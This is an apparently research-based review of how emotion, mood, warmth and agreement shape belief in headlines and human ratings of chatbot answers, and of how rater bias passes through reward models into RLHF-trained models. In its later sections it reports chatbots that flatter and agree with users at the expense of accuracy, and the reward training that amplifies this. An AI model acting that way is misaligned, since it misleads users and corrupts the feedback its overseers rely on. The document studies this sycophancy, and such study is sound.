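Relying on emotion raised belief in false headlines by 10% compared with the control group, from 1.20 to 1.32 points above the bottom of the scale. Even so, the emotion group thought these headlines were more likely false than true. The instructions had no statistically significant effect on belief in true headlines. The evidence that emotion reduced discernment is weaker than the evidence that it raised belief in false headlines. Discernment was significantly lower in the emotion group than in either of the other groups, but a test of all three groups together fell just short of significance (p = 0.069).

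Telling people to rely on reason made no detectable difference compared with a control group given no instruction about reason or emotion. Martel and colleagues suggest that people in the control group were already relying mostly on reason. On a five-point scale, the control group rated their use of emotion at 2.50, compared with 2.06 in the group told to rely on reason and 3.47 in the group told to rely on emotion.

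In the control groups, emotion and reason were linked to belief in different kinds of headlines. People who said they had used more emotion believed false headlines more, but not true ones. People who said they had used more reason believed true headlines more, but were no better at rejecting false ones. Nobody assigned these people to use emotion or reason, so the links may have other causes.

The experiments have two main weaknesses. First, the instruction was blunt, so some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, or reported a gut reaction they did not really believe. Second, the fourth experiment found essentially no effect. Its 1,175 participants came from Lucid, a survey platform whose users resemble the American population more closely than Mechanical Turk workers do. They also followed the instructions less faithfully, which may explain the result.

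### The same claim in calm and emotional words

False news often uses more emotional language than true news, but it also makes different claims, so comparing emotional headlines with calm ones cannot isolate the effect of the wording. Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, solved this problem by writing two versions of each claim, one with negative emotional language. In an invented example, "The city's tap water contains lead" might become "Heartless officials are poisoning our children with lead in the city's tap water."

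Phillips and colleagues found that emotional wording lowered people's belief in claims, although they had expected it to raise belief. In their first experiment, 1,005 people each rated three false claims, in either calm or emotional wording. The belief score averaged five-point ratings of how true the claim was and how much the participant agreed with it. Among participants who saw no fact-check before rating, emotional wording lowered belief by 0.33 points. In a second experiment, 1,002 people rated both calm and emotional claims, and the drop was 0.36 points.

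Fact-checks reduced belief in the emotional versions less than in the calm ones because people already doubted the emotional versions and had less belief to lose. The smaller drop does not mean that emotional falsehoods resist correction.

Both experiments used only false claims, so they could not measure discernment, the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones. To measure it, Phillips and colleagues reanalyzed data from 509 people who had rated 32 headlines, half of them true, on a six-point scale. Emotional wording lowered belief in false headlines by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.14, so discernment rose by 0.21 points. All three experiments randomized which version each person saw, so the wording caused the differences.

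Better discernment does not always mean fewer mistakes overall. The gain from doubting a false headline more (0.35) is larger than the loss from doubting a true one more (0.14), so the gains are larger in total when there are equal numbers of each. But if more than about 71% of the headlines are true, the losses outweigh the gains, because 0.71 × 0.14 is roughly equal to 0.29 × 0.35. Phillips and colleagues give a similar warning, since most of the news people see is true.

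The effect also varied widely from claim to claim. Emotional wording lowered belief by an average of 0.22 points, with a variance between claims of 0.073. If the effects follow a bell curve, emotional wording would raise belief in about one claim in five. The researchers had too few claims to identify which kinds of claims these would be. Adding emotion can also add content, such as the blame placed on officials in the invented sentence about lead.

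Readers could doubt an emotional claim because of the feeling it gives them or because of how it is written. In some pairs of claims in the second experiment, the emotional version had aroused much stronger negative feelings than the other version in an earlier test. In the rest it had not, although it contained emotional language. Belief dropped about two thirds less in the pairs with stronger feelings, the opposite of what should happen if the feelings caused the doubt. Readers therefore seem to have distrusted the style itself, and any emotional reaction may have pushed them slightly toward belief. But each group had only five pairs, so other differences between the claims could explain the result.

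In the same two experiments, participants who reported more negative feelings believed the false claims more, as in the mood study by Martel and colleagues. Emotional wording, by contrast, lowered belief to a similar degree whatever mood people reported.

Phillips and colleagues also studied Community Notes, a program in which users of the social media platform X write notes that correct or add context to posts. Other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The researchers used software to score the emotional language in 58,358 notes. Their model predicted a 63% chance that a rater would find a note helpful if it had little negative language (about 7%), compared with 49% if it had a lot (about 60%). The predicted chance of a helpful rating also fell, from 58% to 54%, as positive language rose from about 1.5% to 16%.

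Rating a note is more like rating an AI answer than judging a headline is, because the rater is assessing an explanation. But a helpfulness rating is not a credibility judgment, and the comparison does not show that emotion itself affects ratings, since people who write emotional notes may also offer weaker evidence.

The posts under the notes showed the opposite pattern, with more emotional language linked to more likes and shares. For example, the expected number of likes rose from 12,185 for posts with very little negative language to 14,057 for posts with a great deal. Readers may give emotional text more attention and approval without finding it more believable.

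### Anger from believing and anger from disbelieving

Lühring, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Emotions in misinformation studies*, measured both mood and emotional reactions. They asked 422 people in Austria about their recent feelings, then had them rate 12 true and 12 false news items about COVID-19 on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants were mostly well educated and left of center, and they distinguished true from false items well, giving false ones an average of 23 and true ones 67.

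Lühring and colleagues found that mood did not predict truth discernment, although they had predicted that it would and had registered that prediction before seeing the data. They argue that their result should count for more than the earlier, exploratory one. However, they asked participants about their feelings over the past few days, not at that moment. They also asked participants to name their emotions after every item, which may have weakened the influence of mood. Phillips and colleagues did find a link between negative mood and belief in false claims, in two larger samples. Whether people in strong moods are more credulous remains unsettled.

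False items made participants angrier than true ones did, and many were angry because they had recognized a falsehood. When they wrote down their first thoughts, participants used words such as "fake", "nonsense" and "bullshit" more often after false items. The anger ratings alone could be mistaken for evidence that false news persuades people by making them angry.

Other participants seem to have been angry at false items because they believed them. People who accepted more misconceptions about COVID-19 were angrier at true items and slightly less angry at false ones. People who were especially good or bad at telling true items from false ones reported more anger at false items than people in between. A U-shaped curve fitted the data only slightly better than a straight line, explaining 2% more of the variation in anger.

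The more anxious a false item made people, the more accurate they thought it was. Fear could make people credulous, but belief can also cause fear, since a person who thinks a vaccine is dangerous has a reason to be frightened. The study cannot separate these explanations because participants rated each item's accuracy before they reported their feelings about it.

Raters of AI answers could be angry for either reason. In the well example, a rater who knows that boiling does not remove nitrate may be furious with the warm answer for putting a baby at risk. That anger would come from a correct judgment, and a developer who discarded angry ratings as biased would lose some of the best ones.

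Newer work has not settled how anger affects judgments of truth. *Negative emotions are linked to higher trust in political statements* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Cognition and Emotion* that linked anger and sadness to greater trust in political statements. The study also linked joy to a weaker tendency to favor statements that suited a person's politics.

### Good moods and trust

Measuring people's moods cannot show whether the moods changed their judgments, so some psychologists have induced moods in the laboratory. *On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust* reviews these experiments, many of them by its author, Forgas, and proposes two ways mood could affect trust. The first is that a good mood brings pleasant thoughts to mind, which makes ambiguous behavior look better. The second is that a good mood signals that a situation is safe, so people rely on what they already believe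 and look less closely at new details, while a bad mood acts as a mild alarm and makes them more careful.

In one experiment, Forgas and Rebekah East told participants that they had done well or badly on an unrelated task, then showed them actors' facial expressions. Participants who were told they had done well thought the expressions were more genuine, and were more confident in their judgments, than those who were told they had done badly. *Affective Influences on Gullibility*, a summary of related experiments, describes an effect in the same direction on judgments of whether statements are true.

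*The influence of affective states on the process of lie detection* measured accuracy on both honest and deceptive messages, so its results bear on how well people tell the two apart as well as how much they trust. In two experiments, people in a negative mood classified both kinds of message more accurately than people in a positive mood. A third experiment varied how plausible a message was and whether the speaker fidgeted or stayed calm. Sad participants judged the message by its plausibility and ignored the fidgeting, while happy participants did the reverse.

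Affect may also change how strongly repetition influences belief. In *Is it all about the feeling?*, repetition had a weaker effect on belief when an unpleasant face followed the statement, though only under some conditions. *Fluency and positivity as possible causes of the truth effect* found that positive experiences influenced ratings of truth but did not explain the effect of repetition, which suggests that repeated statements don't seem true simply because familiarity feels pleasant.

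The mood experiments appear to contradict Martel and colleagues, who found that people in bad moods believed more false headlines. The kind of bad mood may explain part of the difference. Forgas's theory concerns mild, diffuse feelings such as sadness, while the mood questionnaire in Martel's study also covered hostility, fear and distress. In *Anger Increases Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Greenstein and Franklin (2020) made some participants angry and then tested their memory of an event they had watched. Angry participants were more likely to accept false details that the experimenters had suggested. The study tested memory rather than judgments of credibility, but its result is a reason to doubt that every unpleasant mood makes people careful.

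### Emotional content from a distrusted source

People can distrust the source of a story and still let the story change their opinion. Baum and Abdel Rahman tested this with 30 participants in *Emotional news affects social judgments independent of perceived media credibility* (2020). They showed photographs of 24 strangers on the websites of German news outlets, only some of which the participants trusted. Each photograph appeared with a headline about the person's good, bad or neutral behavior. Participants saw every page five times.

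Later, participants saw the faces alone and judged how positive or negative each person was, based on what they had read. They judged people from negative headlines more harshly and people from positive headlines more favorably than people from neutral ones. Their trust in the outlet made no detectable difference, even though they rated the trusted outlets about three points higher than the others on a five-point trustworthiness scale. The researchers also found the same pattern in a brain response, about half a second after the face appeared, that they associate with deliberate evaluation.

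Participants judged people, not the truth of the headlines, so the study does not show that they believed what the distrusted outlets reported. They may have remembered the story and forgotten the source. Because participants were told to judge people by what the headlines had said, they may also have used the story without discounting it. With only 30 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect of the source.

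Baum and Abdel Rahman also describe their earlier experiment, in which words such as "allegedly" did not soften participants' judgments, even though participants understood that the information was doubtful. If the same is true of AI answers, a hedge might make a rater less confident that a claim is true without removing the impression the claim created.

### How far the findings can be reconciled

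The results of Martel and colleagues and of Phillips and colleagues conflict less than their papers' titles suggest. Martel and colleagues changed how readers used their own feelings, while Phillips and colleagues changed the writing, which gave readers a clue about the writer. A person who follows a gut feeling may accept a false headline slightly more easily and still find the same headline less believable in lurid language. The change in wording affected belief in false headlines roughly three times as much as the instruction to rely on emotion (0.35 points against 0.12 on six-point scales), though the two teams used different headlines.

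The wording experiments do challenge a broader theory that emotional language makes falsehoods believable by distracting readers from the facts. Martel and colleagues did not test that theory, and they noted that they had not matched the emotional content of their true and false headlines. Phillips and colleagues did match their claims, and they found the opposite of what the theory predicts, at least when people are thinking about whether a claim is true.

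The findings about mood are harder to reconcile. Strong moods, good or bad, were associated with belief in false headlines in the American study but had no consistent link with it in the Austrian one, while bad moods made people more skeptical in Forgas's experiments. The studies differed in the timing of their questions, the kind of feeling and what participants judged. Each difference could explain some of the disagreement, but no study has varied all three together. *The Impact of Affect on the Perception of Fake News*, a systematic review, separates research on feelings people have before they see false news from research on feelings the news produces. Studies of the second kind are also harder to interpret because a reaction could as easily result from a judgment as cause it.

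### What carries over to AI answers

Alarming headlines are a poor model of a warm chatbot, so readers' distrust of an angry headline doesn't mean raters will see through a warm answer. The wording experiments tested only negative language about the claim itself, whereas a chatbot's sympathy usually concerns the user. "That must be frightening" in an answer about well water makes no claim about nitrate, and a worried parent may read it as kindness where a lurid headline would look like manipulation. The only evidence on positive language comes from Community Notes, whose writers are correcting strangers' posts, not comforting the people who rate the notes.

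The findings may apply more directly to warnings. A chatbot that tells the parent, in strong terms, that nitrate can kill an infant is using negative emotional language to make a true claim. If raters respond as the headline readers did, they will believe that warning slightly less than a calm version. Because most claims in a good chatbot's answers are probably true, distrusting emotional wording in general could make raters less accurate overall.

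The task also differs. Participants in the headline experiments knew they were judging accuracy, which may have made them suspicious of emotional language. Users who press a thumbs-up button are not reminded to consider accuracy, and pressing it may be more like liking a post than judging whether it is true. Emotional posts on X received more likes, so experiments on belief could mislead readers about how emotional wording affects casual ratings.

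The work on good moods may be more relevant to a pleasant assistant. If a friendly answer cheers a rater up, Forgas's theory predicts that the rater will check it less closely. The lie-detection experiment suggests that the rater might also rely on the answer's manner and neglect its plausibility. Both predictions go beyond the evidence, because the moods studied came from something unrelated to the message and the speakers were human.

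No published experiment appears to have put people in a good or bad mood and then measured how they rate AI text, so the idea that distressed raters skew preference data has not been tested directly. The closest work changes the assistant rather than the user's mood. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm an AI assistant was and how much it tailored its advice, then measured whether people relied on it. In every version, 38% to 44% of participants switched from approving a proposal to rejecting it after talking to the assistant. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the assistant's competence predicted greater reliance. Because participants were making a decision, the results do not show whether warmth made any particular claim seem truer.

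## How warmth and agreement change ratings of AI answers

A chatbot can please a user with a warm tone, which includes praise, sympathy, cheerful wording and emojis. It can also please with content that agrees with the user, endorsing what they believe, want or have done. Suppose the parent with the well asks, "I've been boiling the water, so it's safe now, isn't it?" The chatbot could agree without warmth by replying, "Yes, it's safe," or disagree warmly by replying, "You're obviously taking good care of your baby, but boiling doesn't remove nitrate."

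Many answers are warm and also agree with the user. Sycophancy covers both, since it means agreeing with, flattering or validating users at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. Most studies of sycophancy have measured which answer people prefer, how good they think an answer is or how much they trust the chatbot. Few have measured whether people believe a particular claim.

### Tone and agreement in recorded votes

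On the website Chatbot Arena, users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the answer they like better. In April 2025 Arena, the organization behind the site, examined whether the tone of an answer was related to these votes. A Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each conversation and gave the chatbot's side one of five labels, from very negative (angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive) through neutral (calm and factual) to very positive (enthusiastic and highly encouraging). Arena told it to ignore the user's messages and how cheerful the subject was.

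Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. By comparison, the crowd workers in Wu and Aji's study rated an answer with several major factual errors only 66 points below a correct one.

Arena also estimated how the models would rank if their answers were alike in tone, emojis, length and formatting. This adjustment, called sentiment control, extended its earlier style control, which covered only length and formatting. With this adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for expressive answers, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which had a more subdued style, rose.

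Nobody assigned tones to answers at random, so warm wording may not have caused the wins. Arena acknowledges that cheerful answers may also have been better answers. Users influence the tone too. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked for insults with requests such as "Roast me". In a long conversation, a user's approval could even cause the cheerful tone, if a user who likes the first answer says thank you and the chatbot replies cheerfully. A label that covers "supportive" and "encouraging" replies may also measure agreement as well as warmth.

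In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked specifically for agreement in votes from Chatbot Arena and two other sets of preference data, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries each chose among four answers. An AI grader rated every answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. The grader also judged whether the claim was valid, since agreeing with a correct claim is not sycophancy.

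| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Many of these wins were deserved. For example, when users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer led by about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

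The datasets differed most when users were wrong. For invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and -2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred answers that challenged the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people judge answers by different criteria in each setting. Chatbot Arena voters may choose whatever they personally like, while the Community Alignment task may prompt annotators to think about values. The datasets also contain different people, questions and models, so the difference may not come from the instructions.

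### Taking the user's side

Experiments can show cause and effect because researchers decide who sees which answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 2,405 people in the United States. Their earlier version (2025), under the same title, covered two of the experiments and 1,604 people.

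In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each dispute, forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read a reply that either defended the poster or agreed with the forum. The second experiment, with 801 people, used similar replies and varied whether participants thought a human or an AI had written them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot had hidden instructions either to defend or to condemn what the participant had done.

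Participants rated the agreeing replies higher in quality in all three experiments, by 0.64, 0.90 and 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, or increases of 9% to 15%. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the agreeing chatbot 6% to 9% more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Each person saw only one reply or chatbot, so these preferences did not depend on comparing answers side by side.

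The main weakness is the lack of a neutral reply for comparison. In the third experiment, the disagreeing chatbot had to treat the participant's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have rated it lower for condemning them, rather than rating the agreeing chatbot higher for praising them. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies but found that readers often took them as approval.

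Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini. Three had hidden instructions. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement but stay respectful, the "soft-sycophantic" version to support the user and disagree only gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" version to put agreement ahead of accuracy. The default version had no special instructions and served as an ordinary chatbot for comparison.

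Naveed and Fain first tested how well each version stuck to the truth when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The objective version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the default with 59.6%, the soft-sycophantic version with 44.7% and the hard-sycophantic one with 8.7%. Without such pressure, all four scored between 53% and 54.4% on a test of general knowledge, so the instructions changed the model's response to pushback much more than its knowledge.

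Then 200 people each talked with one of the four versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version lower than the default by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Extra sycophancy brought no detectable benefit. The hard-sycophantic version scored an estimated 0.03 points higher than the default for respect and 0.12 points lower for satisfaction. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

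The default version may have left little room for improvement, because in one test it already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version and 89.5% for the hard-sycophantic one. Naveed and Fain also stress that they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. Participants discussed opinions and never chose between a true answer and a false one, so the results don't show that people prefer inaccurate answers.

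A second experiment tested whether the disliked chatbot was more useful. In it, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions. People who worked with the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for the default, but an AI grader found no clear difference in the quality of the finished emails.

### When validation becomes too much

Sycophancy may stop paying off because people notice it. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, tested five degrees of validation in replies to people describing a conflict:

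- critical: questions the user's view
- neutral: takes no side
- affirmative: offers limited, mildly warm support
- sycophantic: praises the user and takes their side
- hyper-sycophantic: flatters the user and glorifies their view

The analysis covered 501 questionnaires about personal conflicts and 502 about conflicts at work. Participants found the replies more sycophantic as the level rose from critical to hyper-sycophantic, with the biggest jump between affirmative and sycophantic. Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical level to the neutral or affirmative one, then fell once the replies became sycophantic. Ratings of the chatbot's warmth also usually peaked at the affirmative level. The exception was personal relationship conflicts, where the chatbot seemed warmer again at the hyper-sycophantic level, perhaps because participants took the replies as emotional support.

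This pattern can fit with the results of Cheng and colleagues, because their experiments compared condemnation with support. Support could have done better than condemnation even if effusive support would have done worse than a mild reply. But the method may also have made participants unusually alert to flattery, because they judged a series of replies and answered questions about whether the AI was "just telling me what I wanted to hear". Someone chatting with a single assistant isn't asked such questions.

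*Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an earlier study, also found that people can lose trust in a sycophantic model. Participants who used one while answering questions followed its output less often than a control group followed an ordinary model's. Their trust in language models fell during the task, while the control group's rose.

However, when people try several chatbots and pick one, many still choose the sycophantic one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which they would most like to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than others to say that their favorite understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave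 the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often called its advice the most objective. People can therefore prefer a sycophantic chatbot because they want pleasant company, without misjudging the quality of its advice.

### How much flattery counts against substance

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, from June 2026, presents ordinary people's votes more favorably. Prolific sells access to study participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that their judgments are valuable. In its HUMAINE project, people talk to two anonymous models about whatever they like, then compare them on task performance, communication style, ease of interaction, and trust and ethics, and name an overall winner. By June 2026, the project had collected 50,769 votes with a clear winner from a pool of 23,707 people in Britain and the United States.

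An AI judge scored the conversations for features like how well the model achieved the user's goal and how sycophantic it was. Prolific then compared how often the more effective answer won without relying on length or flattery with how often a less effective answer won while being longer or more flattering. The first result was 2.49 times as common as the second (95% confidence interval 2.39 to 2.60).

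That ratio leaves out most of the votes. Prolific puts surface wins at 6.6% of contests, rising toward 9%, so the two kinds of win together make up only about a quarter of the total. In many of the other contests, the more effective answer may also have been the longer or more flattering one, and the count cannot show which quality won raters' votes. Prolific thinks surface wins are becoming more common because models are now closer in substance, so tone decides more votes.

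To use more of the data, Prolific calculated odds ratios. Odds are wins divided by losses, so two evenly matched answers each have odds of 1, or a 50% chance of winning. Suppose one answer is more sycophantic than the other by one standard deviation, a typical difference for the pairs in the data. An odds ratio of 1.33 for sycophancy means that the more sycophantic answer's odds rise to 1.33, or a 57% chance of winning (1.33 / 2.33).

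This figure pools all the votes, so it mixes the effect of flattery with differences between models. If a popular model also flattered people more, flattering answers would win more often even if flattery had no effect on votes. Prolific therefore used the Bradley-Terry formula to account for each model's general strength. The adjusted ratio shows whether the more flattering answer wins more often than the strengths of the two models would predict.

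| Feature of the answer | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio after controlling for model strength | Chance of winning after the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieves the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

After the adjustment, the more sycophantic answer has about a 53% chance of winning when the models are otherwise equal. The advantage is small but clear (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.15), and it stayed the same when Prolific also controlled for how well the answer achieved the user's goal. So people seem to reward flattery itself, though less than they reward substance.

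Prolific's explanation for the drop from 1.33 to 1.12 is hard to follow. Prolific attributes the drop to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but weak models lose more often, which would make the pooled ratio too low. Sycophantic answers would have to come more often from popular models for the pooled ratio to be too high. Some of Prolific's observations fit this. It found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tend to be less sycophantic and finish in the bottom half of its preference ranking, although their answers score well for helpfulness and completeness. But the most flattering models also rank near the bottom. The adjusted ratio doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

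"Substance" here means an AI judge's opinion of whether the answer achieved the user's goal, so a judge that missed the error about nitrate could give the warm answer full marks. Prolific also found that answers whose confidence better matched their reliability won slightly less often (odds ratio 0.91). HUMAINE therefore shows that flattery alone seldom decides a vote, but it does not show that voters can recognize false claims.

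### One impression behind several ratings

The HUMAINE votes also suggest a halo effect. Prolific used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could account for a larger set of ratings. A single factor accounted for 65% of the variation in the four specific ratings and the overall choice. That share would be about 20% if people had judged five unrelated qualities separately, and 100% if they had recorded one impression five times.

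Some of that overlap may be accurate, since a model that understands the question well is likely to both perform the task and communicate better. To separate a halo from real differences, researchers would have to change one quality and keep the others fixed, much as Hosking and colleagues did when they showed raters answers to the wrong request. Prolific notes that its models for predicting votes are right about 66% of the time and thinks the match with 65% is probably not a coincidence. But the two percentages measure different things. Guessing would predict 50% of votes correctly but explain none of the variation in ratings, so the similarity is weak evidence of a connection.

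People did sometimes judge the qualities separately. In about 42% of votes, they rated the overall winner higher on nearly every quality. In 41%, they rated the winner higher on one or more qualities and called the others ties. In the remaining 17%, they rated the other model higher on at least one quality, as when someone picked a model but trusted the other one more. These conflicts over trust were especially common in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion. A developer who keeps only the overall choice can't see, for example, that a rater chose the warm answer about well water but trusted it less.

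### Which matters more, agreement or warmth?

In most of these studies, warmth and agreement rose together. The higher levels in Yu and Rau's experiment contained more praise and more agreement. Naveed and Fain say that their instructions did not control tone and agreement separately, so they cannot tell whether people disliked the objective version for disagreeing or for how it disagreed. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a way to measure the difference by dividing perceived sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement.

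Cheng and colleagues separated warmth from agreement in their first experiment. They had GPT-4o rewrite the defending and disapproving replies to sound like a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you", while keeping each reply's content. Defending the person raised a reply's quality rating. The friendly tone had no statistically clear effect on that rating, either by itself or in combination with agreement.

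Agreement raised participants' trust in the chatbot's integrity less when the reply was also friendly, although one end of the confidence interval for this difference was almost exactly zero. People may find agreement less sincere when it comes with friendliness.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adopted their opinion or kept presenting both sides, in either a complimentary or a neutral tone. When the tone was neutral, the chatbot seemed more authentic if it adopted the user's opinion (4.09 on a seven-point scale) than if it presented both sides (3.71). When the tone was complimentary, adopting the user's opinion made it seem less authentic (3.55 compared with 4.03). People who found the chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more.

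The evidence for this reversal is weaker than it first appears. The result was only modestly significant (p = 0.033), and the effect on trust depends on a statistical model of how authenticity and trust were related. Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone. For friendliness and praise, they rated the complimentary chatbot 4.97 and the neutral one 4.81. Separately, compliments made the chatbot seem more like a social companion, which was linked to greater trust.

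In both experiments, plain agreement was at least as effective as agreement with flattery. Raters may miss calm agreement more easily than flattery. The evidence that agreement raises ratings is fairly strong for personal disputes, where Cheng and colleagues found the effect three times. For warmth, the only clear evidence comes from Chatbot Arena's votes, where nobody controlled for agreement.

### From approval to belief

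Cheng and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire that included six items about the chatbot's moral character, including whether it "is truthful", is considerate and has goodwill. Participants rated the truthfulness of the chatbot in general, not the truth of any particular sentence.

Cheng and colleagues came closest to measuring belief when they asked participants how right they had been in the conflict. People who received agreement rated themselves more in the right than people who received disagreement, by 2.07, 1.55 and 1.03 points on a seven-point scale in the three experiments. A friendly tone made no detectable difference to this judgment. But the agreeing and disagreeing replies gave opposite verdicts, so a gap would appear whenever people moved toward the verdict they read. To find out whether agreement is more believable than criticism, researchers would also need a group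 that received no reply, so they could compare how far each verdict moved people from that group's ratings.

Naveed and Fain's results show that a chatbot can make people reconsider their opinions even when they rate it poorly, so approval is a poor measure of influence. Participants liked the objective version least, yet they changed their opinions in about 36% of discussions with it, close to the rate for the other versions. They became less confident in their opinions in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% for the default version.

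In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) ran the most direct test of how warmth affects belief. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. A chatbot suggested an answer to each, and half of its suggestions were wrong. Some participants saw plain answers. Others saw the same answers rewritten with emotional words and emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Because the participants had expressed no opinion for the chatbot to agree with, the experiment could isolate warmth from agreement.

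Participants chose the chatbot's wrong answers more often when the wording was warm. They could search the web and earned a small bonus for each correct answer, so choosing an answer was close to judging its credibility, though someone could pick an option that seemed only slightly more likely to be correct than the other three.

Whether participants checked an answer elsewhere depended mostly on the person, including how much they trusted chatbots in general, and not on the properties of the answer. (Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so using the chatbot may have affected it.) Some participants always checked and others never did. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that a friendly answer misleads people mainly by making them check less. Yazan and colleagues suspect that warmth sways people when they are unsure, which would make it most harmful on questions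 that a rater can't easily answer alone.

*Personalized to Persuade*, a larger experiment by the same researchers, found no such advantage for warmth. In it, 407 people read experts' advice about a fictional flood barrier and then talked to an assistant that argued against that advice. Every version of the assistant made the same arguments, but the warm versions again added emojis and praise for the user's question. When the assistant did not tailor its explanations to the user's background, warmth made it less persuasive, as measured by changes in people's confidence in the experts. Warmth had no detectable effect on their final decisions. The arguments were opinions with no correct answer, so the experiment could not test whether warmth makes a false claim more believable. The evidence that it does comes from the 199 people who answered the six factual questions.

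## How biased ratings pass into a trained model

In Prolific's HUMAINE votes, the more sycophantic of two answers won about 53% of the time after Prolific adjusted for model strength. That preference is small compared with the mistakes raters make on single comparisons, but if it appears across thousands of labels, training can turn it into a large change in how often a model flatters people.

### Why more labels do not remove a shared tilt

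Random errors by raters cancel out as labels accumulate. If a warm answer and a plain one are equally good, chance typically shifts the warm answer's share of preferences from 50% by about 5 percentage points with 100 labels, but by only about half a point with 10,000.

A tilt that many raters share behaves differently, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show with a short derivation. Let p be the probability that a rater chooses the warm answer under normal conditions. Let f be the fraction of labels that raters produce under conditions that change their preferences, and d the size of the change. The average over all labels is then:

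(1 - f) × p + f × (p + d) = p + f × d

If 20% of labels come from raters whose preference for the warm answer is 15 percentage points higher than usual, the average preference rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points, from 50% to 53%. This increase doesn't depend on the number of labels, so a developer who collects a million more under the same conditions will measure the 53% more precisely but will not bring it back to 50%.

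The reward model then learns the raters' bias as if it were quality. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 50% win rate means that two answers have equal scores, and a 53% win rate means a gap of log(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12, if the reward model fits the pair exactly. A real reward model learns from many pairs at once and fits each one only roughly, so the warm style gains a reliable advantage only if it wins slightly too often across many pairs.

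### How training enlarges the gap

In the last step of RLHF, training maximizes the average reward minus the penalty for straying from the starting model:

average reward - λ × KL(new model, starting model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the starting model's. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The larger λ is, the closer the new model stays to the starting one, even when moving further away would earn higher scores.

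The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward / λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A bias that adds 0.12 to the warm answer's reward lead therefore multiplies its odds against the plain answer by e^(0.12 / λ). If λ is 0.1, a value invented for illustration, that factor is e^1.2, or about 3.3. If the starting model wrote the two answers equally often, the trained model writes the warm one 77% of the time, although raters preferred it only 53% of the time.

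With λ at 1, the factor would be 1.13 and the trained model would match the raters' 53%. A weaker penalty exaggerates both their preference and their good judgment. Suppose accuracy gives the plain answer a lead of 0.5. With λ at 0.1, the trained model would write the warm answer 0.7% of the time without the bias and 2.2% with it. The bias still triples the odds, but the model almost always writes the plain answer. A small bias is most dangerous when raters see little else to separate two answers, as when nobody checks the claim about nitrate.

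### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suspect that prolonged stress gives raters a shared bias toward answers that validate a user's feelings immediately and unconditionally, mirror those feelings, and delay practical advice. This bias would differ from sycophancy as most researchers study it, because a stressed rater might prefer a comforting answer even if it endorses none of the user's beliefs.

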